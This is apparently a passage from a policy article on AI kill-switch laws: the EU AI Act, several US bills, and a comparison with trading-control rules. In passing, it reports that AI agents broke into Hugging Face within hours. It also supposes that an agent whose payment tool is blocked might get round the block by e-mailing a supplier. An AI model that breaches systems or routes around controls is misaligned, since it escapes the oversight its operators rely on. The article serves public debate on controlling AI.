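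Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design each system so that people can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and the organisation using it must assign people to oversee it. A company with hiring agents from five vendors might therefore have five stop buttons and no duty to link them so that one decision stops every agent. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

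| Law or proposal | What it covers | Who holds the switch | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | All orders through one broker | The broker | In force |
| RTS 6 | All of one firm's algorithmic orders | The firm | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model and the products built on it | The supplier, under government order if necessary | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A model | The developer | Fast-track attempt blocked |
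| Frontier Act | A company's AI development | The commerce secretary | Under revision |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | An organisation's agents | Guidelines only | Announced in September |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk system | People assigned by its user | Postponed |

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce the bill. His chances may be better then, because he will join the House Democratic leadership and his party will have more seats. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

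### Reasons for a legal switch, and objections

Lieu argues that the government already shuts down AI models but does it badly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu complains that they had to improvise with a trade rule whose only options were doing nothing or a worldwide shutdown.

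His bill would only partly fix this. The department would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, but it wouldn't have to require any of them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists slowing a model down among the abilities companies must maintain. Under the draft text, companies would have to maintain that ability only if the department's rules required it.

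Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a power in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and do no more. His objection about timing is strong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of their work within 13 hours, and OpenAI didn't connect them to the break-in until a week after it ended. With fifteen days to report from that discovery, OpenAI would have had until 4 August.

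Kennedy told FOX 13 Seattle that he wants to keep governments away from the kill switch entirely (*Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, 2026). But a company has to recognise an emergency before it can act, and OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that they didn't need to stop their agents. A government order could at least overrule a company that refuses to stop its agents.

A supplier's switch also can't stop copies of a model running on other people's computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough hardware can run it independently. The bill requires the department to consider how companies release weights when it revises the definitions, but no definition gives a developer control over a copy someone has already downloaded, so the operator of that copy would have to stop it.

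Interrupted services are a more immediate problem. Paul's prescription software might stop in the middle of a working day because of an incident at an unrelated company. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. A backup model could keep some services running, but an agent's prompt may work differently with it, so the operator would need to test the two together in advance.

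Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, also quoted by FOX 13 Seattle, calls a kill switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. Trading law requires both, along with limits that automatically block orders. None of the American AI proposals clearly requires such limits across an operator's whole fleet.

### Where the trading comparison fails

Share orders are easier to control than most agent actions. A broker can total its orders in dollars because each has a price and a quantity, but a deleted file or a leaked merger plan has no such price. Orders also reach an exchange through a limited number of brokers, and the exchange can block a broker that loses control. An agent can send emails, edit databases and call hundreds of outside services without going through anything like an exchange that could block it.

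Mistaken trades are also unusually easy to unwind. Knight's loss was about 7% of the positions it had built up, because other investors would take the shares at some price. An agent that leaks a secret can't reverse the leak in this way. Knight's router could also only send orders, while an agent whose payment tool is blocked might e-mail the supplier and promise to pay later.

Payments are the closest match, since each has an amount and most pass through a bank or card network. A law modelled on Rule 15c3-5 could require the company that executes agents' payments to refuse any that would take a customer's whole fleet over a preset limit. The law would apply whichever models the agents used. It would have caught the fifty purchasing agents if they paid when they ordered, but if they ordered on credit, the bank would see no payments until the invoices came due.
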